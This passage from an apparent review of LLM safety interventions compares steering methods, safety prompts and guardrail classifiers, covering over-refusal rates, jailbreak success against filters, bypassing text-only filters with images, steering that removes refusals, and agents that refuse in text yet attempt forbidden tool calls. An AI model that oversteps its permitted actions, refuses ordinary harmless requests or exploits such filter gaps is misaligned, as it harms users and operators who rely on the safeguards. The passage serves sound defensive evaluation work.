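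| DoLa-L | 85.6 | 235.2 | 10.36 | 44.0 | 12 |
| ROSE | 409.6 | 355.6 | 19.31 | 54.3 | 1,001 |

For bias, DoLa-L takes 20% more total time than Base, and SEA takes 52% more. Per token, DoLa-L takes 65% more time than Base, and SEA only 6% more. The order reverses because DoLa-L writes shorter answers than Base, while SEA writes much longer ones.

Total time measures how long a user waits, while time per token is the better guide for tasks that need answers of a fixed length. Neither measures the quality of the answer. SEA's long answers on this model averaged only 1.53 out of 10 on MT-Bench, so the operator would be paying 52% more for unusable text. DoLa-L's shorter answers scored only 0.17 points below the baseline.

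The table also shows that CAA barely changed the time per token, although Si and colleagues list added latency among the drawbacks of activation editing. Answers with the refusal vector took 25% longer, but nearly all of that delay came from the answers being longer.

*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* calls one of its metrics the "average token generation time ratio", but the formula uses total time per prompt rather than time per token. For DoLa-L, the ratio of times per token would be about 1.65, while the formula would give something closer to 1.20.

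#### Input tokens

Goal Prioritization makes the input ten times as long but takes slightly less total time than Base. Long prompts add less delay than long answers because a model can process prompt tokens in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time. Long prompts still cost more for anyone who pays by the token. Counting input and output together, Goal Prioritization uses 2.8 times as many tokens as Base, and ROSE uses 1.9 times as many.

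Token counts can also understate how much text a model generates. Si and colleagues count output tokens only in the final response, so their count would exclude the analysis that Intention Analysis has the model write in an earlier turn.

#### Memory and arithmetic

The study defines memory overhead as the peak during generation minus the memory in use just before it. This excludes anything a method loads beforehand. For SEA's truthfulness version on the 70-billion-parameter model, the reported overhead is 125 MB, almost the same as Base's 124 MB. But the model with SEA takes up about 7.4 GB more before generation starts. On an 80 GB GPU that already holds 67 GB, this could force an operator to handle fewer requests at once. Comparing each method's peak memory with the baseline's peak would include this extra memory.

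Some researchers count arithmetic operations instead of seconds because the count doesn't depend on the hardware, but it can be a poor guide to delay. DoLa-L converts the outputs of about eight extra layers into token scores at each step. By a rough estimate, this adds 16% to the arithmetic of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the measured time per token rose by 65%. Part of the gap may come from an inefficient implementation.

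ROSE's extra running time is easier to predict. ROSE does a second computation for each token, which roughly doubled the time per token on both the 7- and the 70-billion-parameter models. A fair comparison at equal compute would therefore be with a model that has a safety prompt, writes two answers and keeps the better one. Si and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

### The case for comparing defaults

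A practitioner could object that few operators care about matched comparisons, since most will install a method and keep its published settings. For them, comparing methods at their defaults is more realistic, and a method that fails on a new model until somebody retunes it deserves its bad score. Matched curves may even favour methods that only their inventors know how to tune.

This is a good argument for testing defaults, as Si and colleagues' study usefully did, but a weaker one for ranking methods by their default settings. A default is one person's choice of trade-off, often made for an older model, and the ranking of three safety methods in the over-refusal example above depended entirely on that choice. Si and colleagues call for automatic tuning within a fixed budget, and attribute part of the brittleness they found to hand-picked settings.

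Testing each method twice, once at its default and once after a fixed amount of tuning on separate data, would serve both purposes. The difference between the two results measures how much tuning helps. If it is small, the default is good enough. If it is large, an operator has to plan for tuning on every new model, and may be better off with a slightly weaker method that works immediately.

### What a fair comparison should disclose

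A reader can't check a claim that one method beats another without at least the following:

- **Settings.** The exact prompt, or the layer, coefficient and relative strength η, and for methods that adapt to the input, how often they switched off.
- **What was held equal.** The permitted loss or over-refusal rate, chosen before the test, with the results at one stricter and one looser limit. A method with no acceptable setting should count as having no effect.
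- **Tuning.** How many settings or prompt drafts the team tried for each method, and on which questions. Those questions should not reappear in the final test.
- **Data.** The number of examples each method used, and whether any came from the same source as the test.
- **Unprotected tests.** At least one result on a task with written answers that played no part in choosing the settings.
- **Cost.** Input tokens, all output tokens including hidden ones, total time, time per output token and peak memory, next to the same figures for the baseline on the same hardware.

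## Can an external filter be scored on the same scale as a changed model?

Steering coefficients, divergence from the baseline and capability loss all describe how much an intervention changes a model's answers. A safety prompt or an always-on steering vector can change every answer, including advice on baking bread. An external filter only blocks requests and answers or lets them through, so any answer it lets through is the same as it would have been without the filter.

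A filter's side effects are delay and mistaken blocks, which may fall unevenly across groups, topics or languages. If a filter blocks 1% of the questions in MMLU, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. A filter also can't cause the endless, unusable text that some steered models produced.

Conditional steering combines a filter with a changed model. According to the ACL tutorial *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), most safety steering is conditional and relies on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. A false alarm from the probe changes the answer instead of blocking it, so an evaluator has to test the probe as a classifier and the steering vector as an edit. The tutorial warns that performance drops on unfamiliar data and on harmless prompts that look harmful.

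### Measures for a classifier

Call a harmful request a positive. True positives (TP) are harmful requests that the filter blocks, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless requests that it blocks, and true negatives (TN) are those it passes. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful, recall is the share of harmful requests that were blocked, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that were blocked. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out that high precision doesn't mean a classifier has found most of the risks. A filter that blocked only one request, correctly, would have a precision of 100% no matter how many harmful requests it missed.

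Lowering a filter's threshold for blocking raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### One harmful request in a thousand

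Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only 950 of the filter's 10,940 blocks are correct, a precision of 8.7%. A benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests would not reveal this, because the filter would make 950 correct blocks and 10 wrong ones, a precision of 99%. Accuracy on real traffic is also a poor measure, because the filter classifies 99.0% of the requests correctly, while a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.9%.

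*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, gives a rule that applies to any yes-or-no classifier. The odds that a flagged case is a true positive equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 95 and the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the odds that a block is correct are about 1 to 10.5. For half the blocks to be correct, the ratio would have to be 999, which at 95% recall requires a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

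Few benchmarks can measure a rate that low. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the lowest nonzero rate it can measure is 0.4%. A filter with no false alarms on 3,000 harmless requests could still, at 95% confidence, have a true false-positive rate as high as 0.1%. The AUC doesn't help, because false-positive rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the plot. A filter that caught nothing in that range and everything beyond it would have an AUC of 0.999.

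Low precision matters less if a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. But it also means that the share of requests a filter flags is a poor estimate of how many are harmful. In the example the filter flags 1.09% of requests, eleven times the true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the standard correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

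This recovers the 0.1% if the evaluator knows both rates. But no correction can recover the true share if a judge with low recall flags nothing, as happened on one of the paper's test sets.

### Uneven blocking

An overall false-positive rate also doesn't show whose requests get blocked. Suppose 2% of harmless requests are about chemistry, and the filter wrongly blocks 20% of those but only 0.6% of the rest. The overall rate is still about 1%, even though the service would be much less useful to a chemistry student.

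*GLiGuard* (2026) examines the mistakes of its own small safety classifier. It reports false alarms on figurative uses of words like "punish" and on innocent questions about sensitive subjects, and it attributes many apparent errors to doubtful benchmark labels. Such labels limit how precisely anyone can measure a filter. If 1% of the supposedly harmless prompts are really harmful, a perfect filter will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%.

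A filter's error rates can depend on language as much as on topic. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of guardrails, found that Llama Guard let through 95% of harmful requests written in Bengali, and that Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard let through all of them. The study doesn't report false positives for harmless Bengali requests, so we can't tell whether the filters also wrongly block Bengali speakers more often. An evaluator needs the rates of missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones for each language.

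### Thirteen guardrails on nine attacks

Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, using nine kinds of jailbreak. They report five measures:

- the attack success rate of the whole system, where GPT-4o has to give the answer the maximum harm score
- the share of attacks that pass the guardrail
- the added delay
- the added GPU memory
- the false-positive rate on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful

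The table shows averages over the nine attacks for some of the configurations. "On requests" means the guardrail checks the user's message, and "on answers" means it checks the model's reply.

| Guardrail | Llama 3: attacks that succeed | Llama 3: attacks passed | Vicuna: attacks that succeed | Vicuna: attacks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | – | 0.649 | – |
| SmoothLLM | 0.303 | 0.490 | 0.537 | 0.849 |
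| Llama Guard, on requests | 0.227 | 0.704 | 0.506 | 0.802 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.163 | 0.597 | 0.343 | 0.596 |
| WildGuard, on requests | 0.143 | 0.352 | 0.185 | 0.352 |
| GuardReasoner, on requests | 0.135 | 0.280 | 0.156 | 0.274 |
| GuardReasoner, on answers | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict, did best on both models. It also used the most memory, and the version that checks requests added one of the longest delays. Most of the others added no more than half a second. None defended well against X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against nearly every configuration on both models.

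SmoothLLM made Llama 3 less safe on average. Against one fixed set of multi-turn attacks, the attack success rate rose from 0.227 to 0.893. Apart from random variation, a filter that only removes answers can't raise this rate. SmoothLLM also changes the prompt, because it sends the model several copies of the request with some characters swapped. It is therefore only partly a filter, and an evaluator has to check the answers it lets through.

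The "attacks passed" columns are not comparable between guardrails that read requests and those that read answers. A request filter is scored with a miss for every attack it passes, even if the model then refuses. An answer filter is scored with a miss only if a harmful answer reaches the user, so its two figures are the same. Wang and colleagues name GuardReasoner on answers as the best by this measure, but the request version did slightly better on attack success, which means the same thing for both versions.

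False positive rates varied widely. One version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to look for harmful parts of a request, blocked 22.1% of the harmless prompts that look harmful. GradientCuff had the highest rate on the ordinary instructions, at 8.3%. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of the harmful-looking prompts when given only the request and less than 5% when also given the answer, probably because the answer shows what the user was really asking for.

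Wang and colleagues also combine the five measures into one score by rescaling each from 0 to 1 and averaging them. Prompt Guard ranks first with 0.83, although it lets through about 60% of attacks. GuardReasoner on requests, which has the lowest attack success, ranks last with 0.51. Delay and memory together make up two fifths of the average, and wrong blocks make up one fifth. The ranking also depends on the model being protected. If Vicuna's attack figures replace Llama 3's and the other three scores stay the same, Prompt Guard loses its lead and ties with the other version of SelfDefend at about 0.80.

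### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed evaluations of a filter on real traffic come from Anthropic, which sells the models that the filter protects. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers as the model generates them. Language models generated the training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

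Anthropic evaluated two systems, and their results are easily confused. The first was a prototype filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to release.

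The second system used smaller classifiers, better calibration and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. It raised refusals on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Automated attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The human attackers never targeted this system, so their failure is little evidence of how well a filter with such a low refusal rate resists human attack. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader constitution, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. They also note that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

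Anthropic red-teamed its next version, which also had a low refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the model's activations during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. A flag from the probe doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the probe can have low precision without annoying users. The larger classifier reads each answer together with the request, which makes coded language easier to detect. The table compares four of Anthropic's systems, with the compute of the last-generation classifiers set at 100.

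| System | Compute | Serious vulnerabilities / attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The new classifiers use far less compute than the last generation. If the last generation used about as much compute as the 2025 system, the new ones would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

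The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their last-generation system refused only 0.073%, and two of the alternatives refused less than the final system. The vulnerability counts are also small. If the final system were as vulnerable per query as the last generation, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

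The refusal rate of about 0.05% is also an upper limit on wrong blocks rather than a false-positive rate, because some of the refusals may be correct. That limit is impressively low, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests in ordinary traffic got through.

### A common scale for the whole system

A user who asks for help with a weapon and gets none is in the same position whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. An evaluator can therefore treat the model and everything around it as one system and measure harmful answers delivered, harmless requests served, and cost. Wang and colleagues define attack success for the whole system, counting an attack only if it gets past the guardrail and the model gives a harmful answer.

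The usual score for a filter alone is the probability that it accepts a harmful answer, which is one minus recall. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) calls this residual risk. To calculate how often harmful answers reach the user, an evaluator must also know how often the model writes them. If a filter misses 5% of harmful answers, a model that gives in to 30% of attacks delivers harmful answers to 1.5% of them, while a model that gives in to 1% does so for 0.05%.

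The evaluator also has to count what the user receives, because a blocked answer can still do harm. Anthropic's output classifier stops an answer partway through, after the user has read the beginning. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 10,000 outputs from attacks, and 117 contained harmful information before the cut. During the human red-teaming, a software fault let some users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier on complete answers would have missed both problems.

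Giving each blocked answer the lowest quality rating puts a filter and a prompt on the same scale for harmless requests. The Llama 2 safety prompt lowered Mistral-7B's MT-Bench rating from 8.18 to 7.84. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of the answers would lower the rating from 8.18 to 8.11, since each blocked answer would score 1 and the rest would stay the same. The filter would have to block about 4.7% of the answers to lower the rating as much as the prompt did.

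But interventions with equal averages can affect users very differently. The prompt may make many answers slightly worse, while the filter gives a few people no answer. An operator running a general chatbot might prefer the filter, but one serving chemists might not. A request filter also adds a roughly fixed delay per message, whereas many changes to the model add time per token, so the two can be compared by total waiting time and total compute.

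### Which part did the work?

The whole-system score allows a fair comparison between methods on the same model, but it can't distinguish a good filter from a cautious model. For example, when Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard on two models with the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet, it blocked the same 437 or so each time.

| | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without the filter | 78 | 474 |
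| Successful attacks with the filter | 62 | 194 |
| Successful attacks prevented | 16 | 280 |

Llama 3 would have refused nearly all the attacks that Llama Guard blocked. The filter stopped 44% of all the attacks but only about 21% of those that worked on Llama 3, compared with 59% of those that worked on Vicuna. Whatever made a prompt work on Llama 3 apparently also helped it get past the filter. Multiplying the filter's miss rate by the attack success rate on unfiltered Llama 3 gives an expected 44 successful attacks, but the study found 62.

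A system can look safe even when its filter contributes nothing. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail actually come from it. Two text-only classifiers blocked none of 100 harmful requests when the content arrived as an image, and none of 200 harmless ones. They worked normally on text, but the image never reached them. If the model behind such a filter refused every harmful image, the whole system would get a perfect score. If a less cautious model replaced it, the filter would stop none of the attacks that the new model failed to refuse.

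Removing parts of the system one at a time helps to measure what each contributes. On a sample of the prompts from their red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues found an attack success rate of about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for the trained model. Adding the request classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction. However, the attackers had written these prompts to get past the classifiers, often by changing the question until it was nearly harmless, which probably explains why attacks rarely succeeded even against the model without safety training. The figures therefore don't measure how much safety training helps against ordinary attacks.

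For filters that only block, an evaluator can get the same information from one run. The model answers every test request, and the filter records its verdicts without enforcing them. The evaluator then counts how often the model fails, how often the filter fails, and how often both fail on the same request, which gives scores for the model, the filter and the whole system. Attacks that adapt to being blocked need a separate run with the filter switched on.

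Separate scores are most useful when the operator replaces the model. A filter that reads only text will make the same decisions about the same requests, but a probe depends on the activations of the model it was trained on. GradSafe, which reads the model's gradients, let through 64% of attacks on Llama 3 and over 99% on Vicuna. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps the probe and its threshold fixed, updates the model, and counts the probe as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or at least halves. The AUC can miss this damage. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of requests stays the same, but many more harmless requests cross the threshold.

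## Do results carry over to combined methods and deployed systems?

Adding another intervention can disrupt a well-tuned one, just as updating the model can, because a steering vector changes the activations that a probe reads, and a new system prompt changes the answers that a filter checks. Operators often run a system prompt and several filters on top of safety training, but most papers test one method at a time. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists combining layers as one of the field's four open problems. It warns that a guardrail and a decoding method can together suppress too many harmless answers, even if each looks acceptable alone.

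Methods that were tested separately can produce a wide range of results when combined. Suppose each of three filters wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests. Together they wrongly block 2% if they all make the same mistakes, and 6% if their mistakes never overlap. Combinations of methods that change the model are harder to predict, because one method can also undo the effect of another.

### Eight combinations on Llama 2 7B

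Si and colleagues tested eight combinations, each with one input-level, one internal-level and one output-level method. They picked the eight by hand because running every combination would have taken too much computation. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects. The table shows four of the combinations, with the unmodified model and the Llama 2 safety prompt for comparison. DoLa-H is the version of DoLa that contrasts the final layer with layers in the upper half of the model.

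| Configuration | HarmBench refusals | TruthfulQA (MC2) | BBQ accuracy | XSTest refusals | GCG attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.985 | 0.486 | 0.461 | 0.400 | 0.395 | 6.96 |
| Safety prompt alone | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.421 | 0.910 | 0.290 | 5.88 |
| CB1: safety prompt, SEA for truthfulness, ROSE | 0.985 | 0.551 | 0.420 | 0.370 | 0.235 | 5.91 |
| CB3: safety prompt, SEA for truthfulness, DoLa-H | 1.000 | 0.510 | 0.429 | 0.830 | 0.250 | 6.20 |
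| CB4: safety prompt, SEA for bias, DoLa-H | 0.835 | 0.481 | 0.095 | 0.300 | 0.675 | 1.00 |
| CB7: Intention Analysis, SEA for truthfulness, ROSE | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.358 | 0.810 | 0.020 | 6.34 |

CB3 improved four of the eight trustworthiness and robustness scores, left one unchanged and worsened three. Si and colleagues call it the best overall, saying it improves most of these scores with minimal loss of utility, which is generous. CB3 refused all 200 harmful requests on HarmBench, up from 197, but it also refused 166 of the 200 harmless questions on XSTest, up from 80. That is about 29 extra harmless refusals for each extra harmful one. Its best result is against GCG attacks, which succeeded 50 times in 200, down from 79.

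CB3 looks better when compared with the safety prompt alone, which is the right baseline for an operator who already uses that prompt. Adding the other two layers lowered over-refusal from 0.910 to 0.830 and raised the MT-Bench rating from 5.88 to 6.20. Only the watermark test score, one of eleven, got worse, by 0.003.

An operator who cares about over-refusal would probably choose CB1 instead. It differs from CB3 only in using ROSE in place of DoLa-H, and it refused 92 fewer harmless questions. But it also refused three fewer harmful requests and scored 0.29 points lower on MT-Bench.

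CB7 had the highest TruthfulQA scores and stopped nearly all GCG attacks, but it lost ten points of accuracy on BBQ and refused 81% of the harmless questions. CB4 made the model unusable. SEA for bias alone had lowered the MT-Bench rating to 1.53, and all four combinations that include it scored below 1.9. CB4's BBQ accuracy was 0.095, far below the one in three expected from guessing, so it probably doesn't measure bias.

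The choice of model also weakens the main conclusion. Si and colleagues ran the combinations only on Llama 2 7B, which already refused all but three of the harmful requests on HarmBench. No combination could have shown a convincing safety gain, since refusing those three as well and losing no other refusals gives a p-value of 0.25 on McNemar's test. Three combinations raised BBQ accuracy by 7 to 14 questions in 1,000, but those gains are within sampling error and come from models that could barely write an answer. Mistral-7B would have been more informative because it has far more room to improve. None of the eight combinations includes an external filter.

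### How to test for interaction

If the layers don't affect each other, the combined change should roughly equal the sum of the separate changes. With s(0) as the baseline score, s(A), s(B) and s(C) as the scores with one layer each, and s(ABC) as the score with all three, the interaction is

I = [s(ABC) − s(0)] − [s(A) − s(0)] − [s(B) − s(0)] − [s(C) − s(0)]

The next table does this for the four combinations that still produced usable text. Each prediction is the sum of the single-method results on the same model. CB5 combines Goal Prioritization, SEA for truthfulness and ROSE.

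| Combination | XSTest refusals, predicted | XSTest refusals, measured | MT-Bench, predicted | MT-Bench, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB1 | 0.900 | 0.370 | 5.25 | 5.91 |
| CB3 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 5.33 | 6.20 |
| CB5 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 5.61 | 4.71 |
| CB7 | 0.990 | 0.810 | 4.35 | 6.34 |

Over-refusal in CB3 and CB5 exactly matches the sum of the separate effects, but this is partly luck. The interaction is calculated from five measured rates, so its 95% margin of error is about 18 points, ignoring the pairing of the prompts. CB1's 53-point gap is far outside that margin. Something in CB1 cancelled the over-refusal that the safety prompt causes on its own.

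ROSE is the likely source of the gap, since CB3 has the other two layers and doesn't show it. ROSE's own system prompt may have replaced the Llama 2 prompt. Alternatively, both of ROSE's computations may have included the Llama 2 prompt, in which case the subtraction would remove some of that prompt's tendency to cause refusals. Logging the full text of both prompts would show which happened.

Adding the interventions' separate effects can also give impossible predictions near the ends of a scale. For CB7, it predicts a GCG success rate of −11%. Multiplying the effects predicts attack success better. If the safety prompt lets through 73% of the GCG attacks that work on the base model, SEA 95% and DoLa-H 89%, and the three act independently, together they should let through about 62%. That predicts a success rate of 24.4% for CB3, and the measured rate was 25.0%. For CB1, the same method predicts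 21.3%, compared with a measured 23.5%.

#### Removing one layer at a time

The sum shows whether layers interact, but an operator also needs to know whether each layer is worth keeping. Layer A's contribution to a full system is s(ABC) − s(BC), the loss from removing it. Si and colleagues tested single methods and triples but no pairs, so their results don't give this number for any layer. Fourteen more runs would cover every pair in the eight combinations. They recommend one of those pairs, SEA for truthfulness with ROSE, as a stable configuration, although they never ran it without an input method.

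Testing every subset of k layers takes 2^k runs, or 32 for five layers. Removing one layer at a time takes only k + 1 runs, but it can miss the effect of layers that duplicate each other. If a system prompt and a filter both stop the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, and an operator might conclude that neither is needed. Removing both would show that at least one is.

### Model size

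Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compared five steering methods in *SteeringSafety*, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. DIM removes a difference-of-averages direction from the activations, while ACE resets it to a typical level. PCA and LAT add directions derived from how activations vary, and CAA works as described earlier. The table divides each method's effectiveness, meaning how far it moved the target behaviour in the intended direction, by its entanglement, the benchmark's aggregate measure of side effects on other behaviours. A negative number means the target behaviour got worse.

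| Target and model size | ACE | DIM | LAT | PCA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals, 1.5B | 3.96 | 4.69 | 0.26 | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| Removing refusals, 3B | 8.54 | 7.63 | 0.00 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Removing refusals, 7B | 9.68 | 4.62 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Reducing hallucination, 1.5B | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| Reducing hallucination, 3B | 3.17 | −1.89 | 0.54 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
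| Reducing hallucination, 7B | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reducing bias, 1.5B | −0.23 | −2.75 | 3.53 | 2.46 | −0.23 |
| Reducing bias, 3B | 0.17 | 0.54 | 3.34 | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| Reducing bias, 7B | 2.15 | 6.88 | 8.37 | 5.31 | −0.05 |

Siu and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods is stable across model sizes. This is true of the top methods for two of the three targets, since ACE and DIM are always the best at removing refusals and LAT is always the best at reducing bias. The order of the lower-ranked methods changes with size. DIM has the worst ratio for bias on the smallest model and the second best on the largest, so a team that screened methods on the small model would have discarded a good one. The side effects were more consistent, with social behaviours such as sycophancy the most sensitive to refusal steering at every size.

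The largest of these models is less than five times the size of the smallest. The experiments of Si and colleagues cover a wider range, with Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the effect of size depends on the method:

- The safety prompt did less harm to the larger model. BBQ accuracy fell by 2.4 points instead of 9.8, and MMLU accuracy by 8.1 instead of 17.0.
- ROSE backfired on both, lowering HarmBench refusals by 7.5 points on the smaller model and 18 on the larger.
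- SEA for truthfulness barely changed the smaller model's MT-Bench rating, from 7.50 to 7.45, but left the larger one unable to write usable answers. The two versions used slightly different thresholds, so size may not be the cause.

An operator can't assume that a larger model will tolerate an intervention better. Outside researchers can't test steering or contrastive decoding on the largest commercial models because they lack the necessary access.

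### Long conversations

Most of these tests use one question and one short answer. Siu and colleagues stop free-form answers at 64 tokens, which would hide any damage that builds up later. In April 2026, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* stated that no existing work had evaluated steering over several turns.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* has since reported results from 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five AxBench concepts. Each conversation began with a request, followed by a fixed series of follow-ups that made sense only given the earlier turns. The table shows the share of replies that were fluent and on the concept. CCS is the paper's own method.

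| Method | First reply | Twentieth reply |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| CAA | 36% | 10% |

The gap between CCS and the system prompt grew from almost nothing on the first reply to nine points at the end. Under the system prompt, the model kept writing fluently but drifted away from the concept. With CCS, the share of replies that included the concept rose from 95% to 98%, which implies that the share that included it but were written in broken text grew from about 2% to 18%. CAA fell into repetition loops. The model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them for every new one, so steering one turn can affect all later turns.

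The paper's steering settings were tuned on the first reply. A weaker setting might have done better over 20 turns, so evaluators should tune on conversations as long as the ones users will have.

*DIAL* (2026) asks each question both alone and in conversation, which is a good control for the difficulty of the later questions. Its trained steering method acts on every token, yet over turns 2 to 10 it scored 0.65 lower in conversation than on the same requests asked alone. Its overall score at turn 10 was 0.75. The fix was to include earlier conversation turns in half of the training examples, which kept the score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

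These experiments measure concepts and fluency, not refusals. If a safety prompt faded as quickly as the concept prompt did, an attacker could prolong the conversation until it wore off. An evaluator would have to measure refusals late in a conversation to check whether this happens.

Siu and colleagues tested steering on long documents rather than long conversations, using 180 questions from LongBench v2 with up to 32,000 tokens of input. Steering changed accuracy by at most 6.1 points. They suggest that their steering directions may not apply well to such long inputs. A simpler explanation is that the models' accuracy had little room to fall. Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.1% without steering, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

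### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so an intervention can act at more points and affect more text. *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changed a single activation near the start of the chain and let the model generate the rest without further edits. The paper tested this on three smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, using a separate direction for each of the first five positions.

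The safety gains came mainly from edits at the opening tokens. When Zhang and colleagues forced the chain to begin with particular words, the best positions for editing changed. At one position, about 98% of the net gain came through the change in the next token. Forcing the model to write that token might therefore work almost as well as editing the activation, and it takes less compute, so an evaluator should include it as a control.

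*Chain of Risk* (2026) also edits only once, at the end of the prompt. The strength of the edit depends on how the prompt's activations compare with stored averages for safe and unsafe examples. CAA adds its vector at every token of the answer. A coefficient applied once is far from equivalent to the same coefficient applied 300 times, so a comparison has to report the number of edited tokens as well as the strength.

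### Agents that use tools

An agent can do harm through its actions even if its text is harmless. For example, it could write that it can't share a patient's records and, in the same turn, call the tool that exports them. A test that looks for refusal phrases would count this as a success.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often models refuse a harmful request in text but still attempt forbidden tool calls. It tested six frontier models across six regulated domains, with three system prompts. Even under a system prompt that reinforced safety, this happened 219 times, including some cases from every model.

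The wording of the prompt still changed the rate of safe tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Of the 18 pairwise comparisons between the three prompts across six models, 16 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. A prompt can therefore have a large effect on an agent's actions, but an evaluator can't estimate that effect from the agent's text.

The evidence on agents is narrower for the other families. Si and colleagues leave tool-using agents to future work and suggest, for example, reminding the agent of its goal and limits before each tool call. Neither they nor Siu and colleagues measure tool calls, so their results don't show whether a steering vector that makes a model refuse in text would also stop it from acting.

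### Results with safeguards on and off

Testing a system with its safeguards on and then off shows how much they contribute. The "on" result estimates what users can get now, and the "off" result estimates what they could get if someone found a way round the safeguards. These invented figures show why a reader needs both:

| System | Harmful answers, safeguards off | Harmful answers, safeguards on | Share prevented |
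|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| B | 5% | 2% | 60% |

Systems A and B look equally safe with their safeguards on, but A would be eight times as harmful as B if a jailbreak disabled the safeguards. Readers need both the "on" and "off" results to judge how safe each system is now and how harmful it could become. Anthropic published both figures for automated attacks on its 2025 classifiers.

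*Mind the GAP* made a similar comparison for agents by adding runtime governance, a layer that enforces rules on tool use while the agent runs. The layer reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. If an operator published only the leak rate with governance on, readers couldn't tell how much harm would follow if the layer failed.

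A tester who turns off the classifiers but keeps the system prompt and the safety training is still measuring a protected model. If that model scores low, it may be refusing or it may lack the ability. The difference matters because someone could later remove the refusals and expose an ability that the test missed. The report should therefore define "off" by listing every layer of protection and its state in each run.

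Evaluators should also search for attacks separately with the safeguards on and with them off. They should send the same harmless requests in both states, or the comparison will show what the safeguards prevent but not how much they worsen the system's responses. Even then, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the safeguards, so a developer who wants to drop or replace one has to test the system without it.
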